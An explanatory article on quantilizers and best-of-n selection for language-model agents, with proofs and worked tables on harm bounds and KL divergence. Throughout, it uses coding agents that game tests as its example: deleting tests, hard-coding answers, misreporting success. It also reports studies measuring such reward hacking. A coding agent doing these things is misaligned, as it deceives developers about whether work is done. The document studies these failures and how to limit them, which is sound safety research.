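# Quantilization and best-of-n selection for language-model agents

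## Choosing one action from several proposals

Quantilization and best-of-n selection are two rules for choosing one of a language model's possible outputs. In both, the model proposes several actions, plans or complete attempts at a task, a program scores each proposal, and the rule uses the scores to choose one. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what people want, so a rule that favours high scores also favours proposals that score well without doing what people want. The two rules differ in how strongly they favour the highest-scoring proposals.

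### Agents and their candidates

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, called the prompt. It writes one small piece of text at a time, drawing each piece at random according to its probability. An unusual draw early on can change everything after it, so the same prompt run twice may give two quite different answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a language model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses.

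The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary software around the model. *SkVM* (2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The model receives a task, reasons about it, and requests a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request and returns the result for the model to reason about, and the loop repeats until the task is done. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a widely used harness.

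The harness also controls how the model samples. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) notes that its settings include the temperature, which controls how random the samples are. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness controls when checks run and how several model calls are organized. Generating ten proposals, scoring them and keeping one is therefore a job for the harness, and the model's input need not mention it.

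Each proposal is a *candidate*, which can be as small as the next command or as large as a complete attempt with dozens of tool calls. The *base distribution* gives the probability of generating each candidate before any selection. It depends on the model, the prompt, the tools and the harness settings. There are far too many possible texts to list, so in practice a harness gets information about the distribution by drawing samples.

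### A bug to fix

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes some of a software project's tests fail. These tests are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with expected answers. The harness runs the agent several times from the same prompt, each time on a fresh copy of the project. Each run produces a finished set of edits, called a candidate. The harness then runs the tests on each candidate, ranks the candidates by the number of tests passed, and gives one to the developer.

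Most candidates attempt a real repair. Some work, some fix only half the problem, and some miss it. Of the few that do something else, one deletes or rewrites the failing tests. Another leaves the faulty code alone and adds a line that recognizes the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers, which is called hard-coding or special-casing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) shows this with a function for recognizing prime numbers and a faulty test that passes only if 7 is not prime. The agent's code passes by returning "false" whenever the input is 7. The harness in our example runs the test files as each candidate left them, so tampering and hard-coding can both reach a perfect count.

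The *score* is the computable number that ranks candidates, which here is the number of tests passed. In other settings it is a judge's rating or the output of a reward model, a second model that estimates how good an answer is. The *true goal* is what the developer wants, which here is the bug fixed, nothing else broken, and code that other people can maintain. Much of the technical literature uses other terms for these two. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call them a proxy reward and a true or "gold" reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true goal into an explicit part, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit part, which the designer left out.

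*Gaming* means getting a high score in a way that fails the true goal. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. A clumsy but honest code fix that fails the tests is not gaming, and neither is a failed attempt at tampering that leaves the score low. Gaming can also happen outside coding, as in one of their settings where an agent short of its sales quota can meet it by recording a sale that does not count. It predates language models too. Carey's examples include a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and maximized its points by circling one bonus instead of finishing the race.

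### How far passing tests is from fixing the bug

Passing tests is about as good a score as most real tasks offer, so its failures are instructive. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds coding tasks scored by tests to train its own models. They take a real change that resolved a reported problem, separate the repair from the tests that came with it, and return the project to its earlier, broken state. They accept a set of tests only if the broken version fails it and the repaired version passes. This check shows that the tests can distinguish the original repair from no repair, but it doesn't rule out other changes that pass without fixing the problem.

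A code fix that passes its tests is often not good enough to merge, even when the agent hasn't gamed the tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written fixes to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Their objections ranged from poor style to leaving the reported problem unsolved. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise after feedback, so the study is better evidence about what the benchmark score means than about what agents can do.

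A working solution can also score too low. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes this to programmers writing such tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. Selecting by score can therefore rank a sound repair below a candidate that hard-codes the answers.

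How often candidates game the tests depends heavily on the circumstances. The Qwen Team's automated review of one of their models' attempts at bug-fixing tasks flagged tampering with tests in 3.69% of attempts (47% of which passed), tampering with the evaluation software in 8.25% (41% passed), and fitting the code to the visible tests in 30% (52% passed). The overall pass rate was 60%, and attempts that fetched a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time. Agents may resort to tampering when a task is going badly, so the comparison does not prove that tampering lowers the chance of passing. But many attempted shortcuts fail, and a rule that picks by score promotes only the ones that succeed.

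Zhong and colleagues measured successful shortcuts directly by altering tests to contradict the written task, so that any pass had to come from a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set drawn from real multi-file projects, but only 2.9% in the matching set of short, self-contained problems. On another set of short problems, its rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. Changing the prompt therefore greatly changed the base distribution, even though the model was the same.

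Commercial products show the behaviour too. *EvilGenie* (2025) documents explicit gaming by OpenAI's Codex and by Claude Code in an environment that made it easy. Gaming looks rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

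The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on new problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, for instance by searching the project's history for a later fix, and the attempts clustered on the hardest problems. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Probably only a few candidates game the tests when the bug is ordinary, but more do when it is very hard.

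The difficulty of the bug also affects whether honest candidates tie with gamed ones at the top of the ranking. Many do on an easy bug because they pass every test, but on a hard bug every honest candidate may fail at least one test, which can leave a gamed candidate alone at the top.

### The two rules

Best-of-n draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n makes a high score likelier and costs more computation.

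A quantilizer scores every action the base distribution could propose and keeps the top fraction q, such as the best tenth. It then picks one action at random from that fraction, with each action's chance proportional to its base probability.

Best-of-n needs only samples and a score, and engineers use it widely. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as part of theoretical work on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer's appeal is a guarantee that expected harm stays within a known multiple of the harm from the base distribution. However, *Quantilization*, a short entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

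A larger n or a smaller q increases selection pressure, meaning how strongly the rule favours high scores. Khalaf and colleagues compare the danger of strong selection pressure to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring candidate out of many is likely to be one whose score overstates its quality.

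### How far selection moves the probabilities

Two quantities describe what a rule does to the base distribution. The *density ratio* of a candidate is its probability after selection divided by its probability before. A ratio of 1 means that selection left the candidate's chances alone, and a ratio of 0 means that selection ruled it out. Take a model that can propose only three plans:

| Plan | Probability before selection | Probability after selection | Density ratio |
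|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 49% | 30% | 0.61 |
| C | 1% | 10% | 10 |

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) summarizes the last column in one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, with each plan weighted by its probability after selection. With natural logarithms, A contributes 0.11, B contributes −0.15 and C contributes 0.23, for a total of about 0.19. The total would be 0 if selection changed nothing. Researchers often set a limit on KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, poses the problem of finding the highest expected score within such a limit.

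A KL divergence of 0.19 corresponds to a typical density ratio of about 1.2, yet plan C is now ten times as likely. That is welcome if C is an unusual but sound repair, but if C deletes the tests, one job in ten now ends with deleted tests instead of one in a hundred. A limit on the density ratio applies to each candidate separately, while a limit on KL divergence applies only to an average and can let a rare candidate become much more likely.

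Neither quantity measures how good the base distribution was. If gaming starts out rare, milder selection should keep it fairly rare, though it would pass over some of the best honest work. But a modern coding agent runs the tests, reads the failures and revises its patch, often many times, before it submits a candidate to the harness. Its developers may also have trained it with passing tests as the reward, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming after reinforcement learning of this general kind in all four pairs of models they compared. Gaming may then be common before the harness selects anything. This leaves two questions: whether milder selection reduces gaming when selection causes it, and whether the answer changes when each candidate is itself the result of a search for a high score.

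## How a quantilizer chooses and what it guarantees

A quantilizer limits how much selection can raise the probability of any one candidate. Its guarantee about harm follows from this limit and doesn't require knowing in advance which candidates are harmful. The guarantee works when the score leaves out mostly harm, but it weakens or disappears when candidates can have large benefits that the score misses.

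### The rule

D(a) is the base probability of a candidate a, S(a) is its score, and Q(a) is its probability after selection. In Taylor's definition, as Carey restates it, a quantilizer with fraction q (0 < q ≤ 1) sorts the candidates by score and works down from the highest until their base probabilities add up to q. Each candidate above this cut-off gets Q(a) = D(a)/q. The candidate that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and those below it get none.

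Here is a quantilizer with q = 0.2 choosing among four candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Base probability | Probability after selection | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| X | 80 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Y | 60 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Z | 40 | 60% | 0% | 0 |

W and X together make up 15% of the base distribution, so the top fifth also includes 5 of Y's 25 percentage points. The average score rises from 51.5 to 77.5. W has the highest score, but X is twice as likely as W, as it was before selection.

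The fraction q measures probability, not the number of candidates. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on LessWrong, asked whether a superintelligent system could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. Splitting W into a thousand near-copies that share its original 5% changes nothing. The trick would work only if the system could raise the dangerous action's total base probability. The reply was that the base distribution should come from something people already trust, such as a learned model of what human experts do.

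A score like "tests passed" produces many ties, so a quantilizer needs a rule for handling them. Carey's version of the definition puts tied candidates in any order. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits a tie at the cut-off in proportion to base probability, which avoids favouring one tied candidate by accident.

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, so it imitates humans if that distribution describes human behaviour. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to candidates with nonzero base probability. In the table, it always picks W when q is 0.05 or less.

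MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of "satisficing", which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A simple satisficer accepts any plan above some threshold, even an extreme one. Taylor et al. (2016) give the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the target. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer is unlikely to do either if the base distribution gives such plans very little probability, because it preserves the relative probabilities of the plans that pass its cut-off.

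### The limit on harm

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of a candidate, meaning harm that the score leaves out. Assume only that this cost is never negative. The guarantee then takes three steps:

1. For every candidate, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Candidates above the cut-off sit exactly at this ceiling and those below it have probability 0. The one at the cut-off cannot exceed the ceiling, because at most all of its base probability lies inside the top fraction.
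2. Multiplying both sides by the cost gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q. The inequality keeps its direction because c(a) is not negative.
3. Adding up over all candidates gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side of the last line is the expected cost after selection, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

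The bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at every step of a long task, the factor can multiply across steps, a problem covered in a later section.

Now return to the coding agent. Suppose that 1% of its candidates tamper with the tests, and that on a hard bug these candidates have the top of the ranking to themselves. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top tenth, of which they make up a tenth, so it tampers 10% of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer draws from the top hundredth, which contains nothing else, so it always tampers. On an easy bug, suppose that another 49% of candidates are honest and also pass every test. If the quantilizer splits ties by base probability, the chance of tampering stays low:

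| q | Chance of tampering, hard bug | Chance of tampering, easy bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 2% |

The hard-bug column shows the worst case the bound allows. Any other ranking of the same candidates gives an equal or lower chance of tampering, so someone who knows only the 1% base rate can still rely on 10% as the upper limit for q = 0.1.

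That figure also shows the bound's main weakness. It limits only how many times more likely tampering can become, so the absolute limit depends on the base rate. If 10% of candidates tampered to begin with, the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer would be 100%, which is no protection. To guarantee tampering below 5% with q = 0.1, a designer needs a base rate below 0.5%. If the outcome is catastrophic, even a small base probability may be unacceptable when multiplied by ten.

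Taylor et al. say the main problem with quantilizers is that the base distribution has to meet two demands at once: a random draw from its top 1% should probably solve the task, and a random draw from the whole distribution should be safe. These demands conflict when ordinary behaviour almost never solves the task. A later section discusses whether a language model can supply a distribution that meets both.

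Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) argues that a quantilizer built on a model that imitates people becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more capable than the model alone. Lowering q gives better plans, but the trusted distribution rarely produces them. A commenter replied that quantilizers were never supposed to make an imitative model safer, only to be safer than systems that don't imitate at all, in cases where the base really is safe and light filtering is enough to do the task. That seems right, and it narrows the claim. Quantilization gives some extra performance with a known limit on the added risk, but it cannot make the result safer than the base distribution in the worst case.

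### Why no rule with the same limit scores higher

Other rules could stay under the same ceiling, for example by mixing the top candidates with some from the middle or by spreading probability more smoothly. Taylor proved that none of them gets a higher expected score.

The first part of the argument shows that a rule can guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base cost, whatever the cost turns out to be, only if it keeps every density ratio at or below 1/q. Suppose a rule exceeds this ceiling by choosing some candidate a with probability greater than D(a)/q. If a has a hidden cost of 1 and all the other candidates have a cost of 0, the expected cost is D(a) under the base distribution and more than D(a)/q under the rule, which breaks the guarantee.

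The second part compares the quantilizer's probabilities Q with those of any other rule P that respects the ceiling. Let M be the score at the cut-off, and look at this product for each candidate:

(Q(a) − P(a)) × (S(a) − M)

The product of the two factors is never negative. If the candidate scores above M, the quantilizer assigns it the maximum allowed probability, so both factors are zero or positive. If it scores below M, the quantilizer assigns it zero probability, so both factors are zero or negative, and their product is still at least zero. If it scores exactly M, the product is zero.

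The sum of these products over all candidates is therefore also nonnegative. Because Q and P each add up to 1, the terms containing M cancel, leaving Σ Q(a)S(a) ≥ Σ P(a)S(a), so the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as the other rule's. In the four-candidate example, no rule that keeps every density ratio at 5 or less can average more than 77.5.

One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. Staying close to a trusted policy is a common idea, and developers already apply it when they train language models with a KL-divergence penalty. The theorem adds an exact answer for the case where someone can specify a safe distribution but knows nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative.

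The proof also shows why a quantilizer doesn't discard the very highest scores, even if they are the most suspicious. A rule that drew from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth would still have density ratios of up to 10, so its worst case would be just as bad, and its expected score would be lower. This reasoning depends on knowing nothing about where the harm lies. According to an answer to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*, cutting off the top can be the best policy if the score becomes unreliable fast enough near the top. On the hard bug, discarding the top 1% would remove all the tampering. On the easy bug, it would remove hardly any, because the tampering candidates are scattered among honest ones with the same score.

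### What happens when the score also misses benefits

The bound assumes that the hidden part of the true goal can only make actions worse than their scores suggest. It can also make them better, and this causes more trouble than one might expect.

Suppose that 5% of the candidates in a base distribution have a hidden harm of 100 points and another 5% have a hidden benefit of 100 points. The two cancel on average, so the base distribution looks harmless. But a 0.1-quantilizer's top tenth might contain all the harmful candidates and none of the beneficial ones, which would make its average hidden harm 50 points. This is within the bound, which allows a tenfold increase over the base distribution's expected harm of 5 points. However, someone who looked only at the net effect would have thought the starting level was zero. MIRI's summary lists this among the weaknesses that Taylor identified,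 saying that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

Carey turns the problem into a set of theorems. He writes the true goal as the score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the base distribution. He assumes this because a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will usually respect it when demonstrating the task. For each selection rule, he asks what true performance it can guarantee in the worst case this assumption allows.

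If the hidden part is never positive, the cost bound applies directly, and a q-quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected score minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the expected score and the penalty, so an intermediate value is usually best. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k = 0.5, for example, the top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, and the guarantee is 100 − 50q − 0.5/q. This reaches its maximum of 90 at q = 0.1. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees only 49.5. A 0.01-quantilizer guarantees the same amount, because its higher expected score of 99.5 comes with a penalty of 50.

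If the hidden part can be positive but never exceeds some limit b, the same argument applies to b minus the hidden part, which is never negative. The guarantee then falls by a further b(1 − q)/q, which grows quickly as q shrinks. With b = 5, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 45, which is worse than imitation, while a milder quantilizer with q of about a third still guarantees about 72.

Quantilizers do badly in the other two cases. Suppose first that harm has a limit and benefits do not. In the worst case, every candidate in the top fraction carries the maximum harm, and the quantilizer has discarded candidates with large benefits. A maximizer faces the same maximum harm but gets a higher score, so it has the better guarantee. If the possible harm is too large to accept, imitation does better than both because it keeps the benefits along with the harms. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee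 more than the better of maximizing and imitation.

When harm and benefit are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Any other rule makes at least one candidate more likely than it is under the base distribution and at least one less likely. If the first candidate is enormously harmful and the second enormously beneficial, balanced so that the base average stays at −k, the rule's performance can be arbitrarily bad.

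With the same evenly spread scores and k = 0.5, the guarantees compare as follows:

| What the score leaves out | Maximizing | 0.1-quantilizer | Imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, no benefit | none | 90 | 49.5 |
| Harm of at most 20, benefit of any size | 80 | 75 | 49.5 |
| Harm of at most 90, benefit of any size | 10 | 5 | 49.5 |
| Harm and benefit of any size | none | none | 49.5 |

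The derivation shows that the guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden benefit. Individual hidden costs can be arbitrarily large, provided that their average over the base distribution is finite. A commenter on Jermyn's post wrote that the guarantee relies on an upper limit to each action's hidden cost, and Jermyn agreed, but the derivation doesn't require that limit.

Which case applies depends on the task. Bug-fixing is fairly close to the favourable case. A patch that passes its tests may do serious harm that the tests miss, such as deleting a user's data, but it is unlikely to have an enormous benefit that they miss. Badly written tests do miss some benefit by rejecting working repairs, but that benefit is worth no more than a working repair. Business and policy decisions are further from the favourable case, since an agent's ordinary choices there can have large effects in both directions.

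### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In each, he gave the learning system a flawed score and kept a separate measure of true performance.

- In *Mountain Car*, a car has to get out of a valley as fast as possible, and the score rewarded being far to the right. Carey used 901 demonstrations.
- In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, and the score rewarded leaning forward. He used 3,835 demonstrations.
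- In *Video Pinball*, the score was the game's own points. True performance subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and earns points indefinitely. He used 380 demonstrations from an existing collection of human play.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed score and trained a neural network to copy only those in the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. He compared the quantilizer with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the flawed score.

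All three maximizers gamed the score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

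The clear success came in Hopper, even though the guarantee applies only to Pinball, the one game of the three where the hidden part has an upper limit. This is probably because people who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to play better, so ranking by the flawed score picked out good demonstrations. The number of demonstrations may also matter, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. Carey notes that his quantilizers only approximate the rule in the theorems, because they work from a sample of the base distribution and the network copies it imperfectly.

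These 2019 experiments were small and provide little evidence about language-model agents. They suggest that a quantilizer's practical value depends on whether actions that score highly within the base distribution also tend to perform well, which the worst-case theorems do not account for. Later work on other forms of mild selection has not shown dramatic gains either. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit from softer selection in models that control robots.

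### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

A different objection, from a 2021 LessWrong post, is that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with limited output. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can pick out one item from a list of 2ⁿ. According to the post, a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ can do about as much as a maximizer whose output is n bits long. That length is log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 for q = 0.01.

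The argument works in both directions. If we draw a long list of random candidates from the base distribution, about one in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction, so one probably appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. A maximizer can therefore use about n bits to specify a candidate as good as the quantilizer's, by giving its position in the list. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random strategies, and a strategy that takes n bits to describe turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws, then the best n-bit strategy makes up about 1/2ⁿ of the distribution. A quantilizer with q near that value will find something at least as good. The post concludes that quantilization offers nothing new, because people had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it an unsatisfactory way to control the AI.

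The first half of the argument is sound and matches a standard measure. When the cut-off falls cleanly between candidates, every selected candidate has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), or log₂(1/q) in bits. Jermyn makes a related complaint that going from q = 1 to q = 0.01 gains fewer than seven bits of selection but takes about a hundred times as much computation, because the model has to generate about a hundred candidates to get one from the top hundredth. Jermyn thinks a developer who wants more capability would do better to train a larger model for longer.

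The second half depends on the base distribution being random. Almost all random commands to a robot make it twitch, so a quantilizer would need a very small q to get anything useful, and would then search almost as freely as a maximizer. Suppose the base distribution instead imitates people who steer the robot by remote control and make coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer has two bits of choice and should succeed nearly always, because successes fill more than the top quarter. Those two bits only choose among things that people do with the controls. Letting the quantilizer freely choose a two-bit output would be a different kind of limit, because a short message can have large effects.

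Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about quantilizers has a similar scope. It covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which makes every outcome equally likely. Like a maximizer, such a quantilizer is at least as likely to end up in a larger set of options as in a smaller one, for most ways of scoring the outcomes. Staying in operation and acquiring resources usually keep more options open, so this resembles a worrying tendency to seek power. The theorem is a good reason not to use a uniform base distribution, but it does not automatically carry over to a base distribution in which seizing resources is very rare, because there the larger set of outcomes no longer has the larger share of the probability.

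The comparison with a maximizer is therefore accurate about the amount of selection but misleading about what the selection applies to. A quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution, and the bits of selection measure how far the quantilizer can depart from that distribution.

A quantilizer can be built by sampling, without listing every possible candidate. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes how to do this in two steps. The first is to draw many samples from a model one considers safe and score them, to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q. The second is to keep drawing new candidates until one scores above that mark. The second step takes 1/q draws on average, and each draw may be a complete attempt at a programming task. The commenter also suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw a fixed number of candidates and take the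 best.

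## What best-of-n does to the base distribution

Taking the best of n candidates is simpler than finding a quantilizer's cut-off, and it similarly guarantees that no candidate becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A quantilizer with the same limit reaches higher scores than best-of-n. If the two are instead matched on KL divergence, best-of-n reaches higher scores, but a low KL divergence does little on its own to rule out rare disasters.

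### The distribution after selection

The calculation is easiest with percentiles instead of raw scores. A candidate's percentile u is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than it, so a candidate at u = 0.9 does at least as well as 90% of random draws. If ties never occur, the percentiles of random draws from the base distribution are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The winner of n draws lies below a given percentile u only if all n draws do. Each draw has probability u of landing there, and the draws are independent, so the probability is uⁿ. The rate at which uⁿ grows as u rises is the density of the winner's percentile:

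n·uⁿ⁻¹

The base density is 1 at every percentile, so this expression is also the density ratio. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes best-of-n as a reweighting of the model's own distribution. With n = 10, a candidate at the top becomes 10 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely. A candidate at about the 77th percentile is as likely as before, and a median candidate becomes about 50 times less likely.

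Real candidates are discrete, each with its own probability. For a finite set of candidates with distinct scores, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact probability that best-of-n picks a given candidate a. Let F be the total base probability of the candidates that score no higher than a, and let G be the total for those that score strictly lower. The probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, because best-of-n picks a when every draw scores no higher than a and at least one draw is a itself.

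The four candidates from the earlier quantilizer example show how the rules differ. A 0.2-quantilizer and best-of-5 both have a limit of 5 on the density ratio:

| Candidate | Score | Base probability | After best-of-5 | After a 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| X | 80 | 10% | 33.0% | 50% |
| Y | 60 | 25% | 36.6% | 25% |
| Z | 40 | 60% | 7.8% | 0% |

Best-of-5 still picks Z about 8% of the time, because sometimes all five draws are Z. Its average score is 71.8, compared with 77.5 for the quantilizer and 51.5 for the base distribution.

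### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The logarithm of this density ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the KL divergence is its average over selected candidates. The first term is a constant, so only log u needs averaging, and its average under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is −1/n. This gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The same density gives the winner's average percentile, n/(n + 1).

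| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Each row takes four times as much computation as the one before and adds less than log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Going from 64 samples to 256 raises the winner's average percentile by only about one point. The gain in raw score could be much larger if a few rare candidates score far above the rest.

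### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, and that the true value can be far lower. Papers on language models from 2020 onwards had quoted the formula as exact.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the good output's probability rises from 50% towards 100%. This probability can at most double, so the KL divergence from the base distribution never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 4.55 at n = 256, and it grows without limit.

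The error comes from treating every percentile as a separate candidate. In the example, the good output covers every percentile from 0.5 to 1. The formula gives the upper end of that range a much higher density ratio than the lower end, even though both ends are the same output. Averaging the ratio over the range gives a smaller KL divergence.

This also suggests a general proof. The formula is exact for percentiles, and the same procedure converts percentiles into candidates before and after selection. This procedure can merge several percentiles into one candidate, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the KL divergence between the two distributions. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound this way, using exponentially distributed random numbers instead of percentiles. The proof covers tied scores,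 provided that selection among tied candidates follows their base probabilities, as it does when the first one drawn is kept.

The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no candidate has a base probability above δ and all scores are distinct. With n = 10 and δ equal to one in a million, the error is below 0.0002 nats. Gui and colleagues argue that language models normally satisfy this condition, because there are so many possible responses and each is so improbable.

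Short factual answers are an exception. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B IT on a few hand-picked prompts. For questions such as the capital of France, where the model mostly repeats one answer, the formula gave a value that was clearly too high once n reached about 20. They also propose an estimate that uses the selected response's base probability, which a language model can compute. This estimate was much closer to the true value.

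A coding agent's complete attempts are long, so two are rarely identical, but their scores often tie, and ties have the same effect as duplicates. Suppose the score records only whether every test passed, and half of all candidates pass. Best-of-n then at most doubles the probability of each passing candidate, however different their code is, and the KL divergence again stays below log 2. Drawing 256 candidates instead of 10 would add almost no selection pressure.

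Researchers often compare alignment methods by plotting performance against KL divergence. Since the formula can only overstate the divergence, curves that rely on it may make best-of-n look worse than it is.

One common measure of performance in these plots is the win rate, the probability that a selected candidate outscores a fresh draw from the base distribution, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate is at most n/(n + 1). Suppose we draw n + 1 candidates, use best-of-n to select from the first n, and compare the selected candidate with the last one. Without ties, each candidate is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

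Ties lower this figure. As n grows, the win rate approaches 100% minus half the base probability of the top score. In the two-output example, that limit is 75%, because the opponent is also good half the time. The win rate is also computed from the same score used for selection, so a candidate that gets the top score by tampering counts as a winner.

### The limit on each candidate

A selection rule can return a candidate only if that candidate appears among the n draws. Each draw has probability D(a) of producing candidate a, so the probability that a appears at least once is at most n·D(a). The probability of selecting a therefore cannot exceed this amount either:

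Q(a) ≤ n·D(a)

Sriraman and Block (2026) prove this limit for best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Their proof does not require the winner to have the highest score, so the limit holds for any way of choosing among n independent samples, even if a biased judge, a broken test suite or a saboteur makes the choice. The limit does require every sample to come from the trusted base distribution. An agent that reads its failed attempts before writing the next one does not meet this requirement, because it samples from a different distribution each time.

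The argument that limits harm from quantilizers also applies to best-of-n. If hidden costs are never negative, the expected cost of best-of-n is at most n times that of the base distribution, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

The same limit bounds how often a flawed score can rank two candidates wrongly. Suppose that in 1% of pairs of random base candidates, the score and the true goal disagree about which candidate is better. Sriraman and Block show that when one candidate in each pair comes from best-of-n instead, the disagreement rises to at most n%. Best-of-10 has a win rate of about 91% by the score when there are no ties, so its win rate by the true goal must be at least about 81%. For best-of-100, the bound allows disagreement in every pair, so it guarantees no minimum win rate by the true goal.

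### Comparing best-of-n with quantilizers

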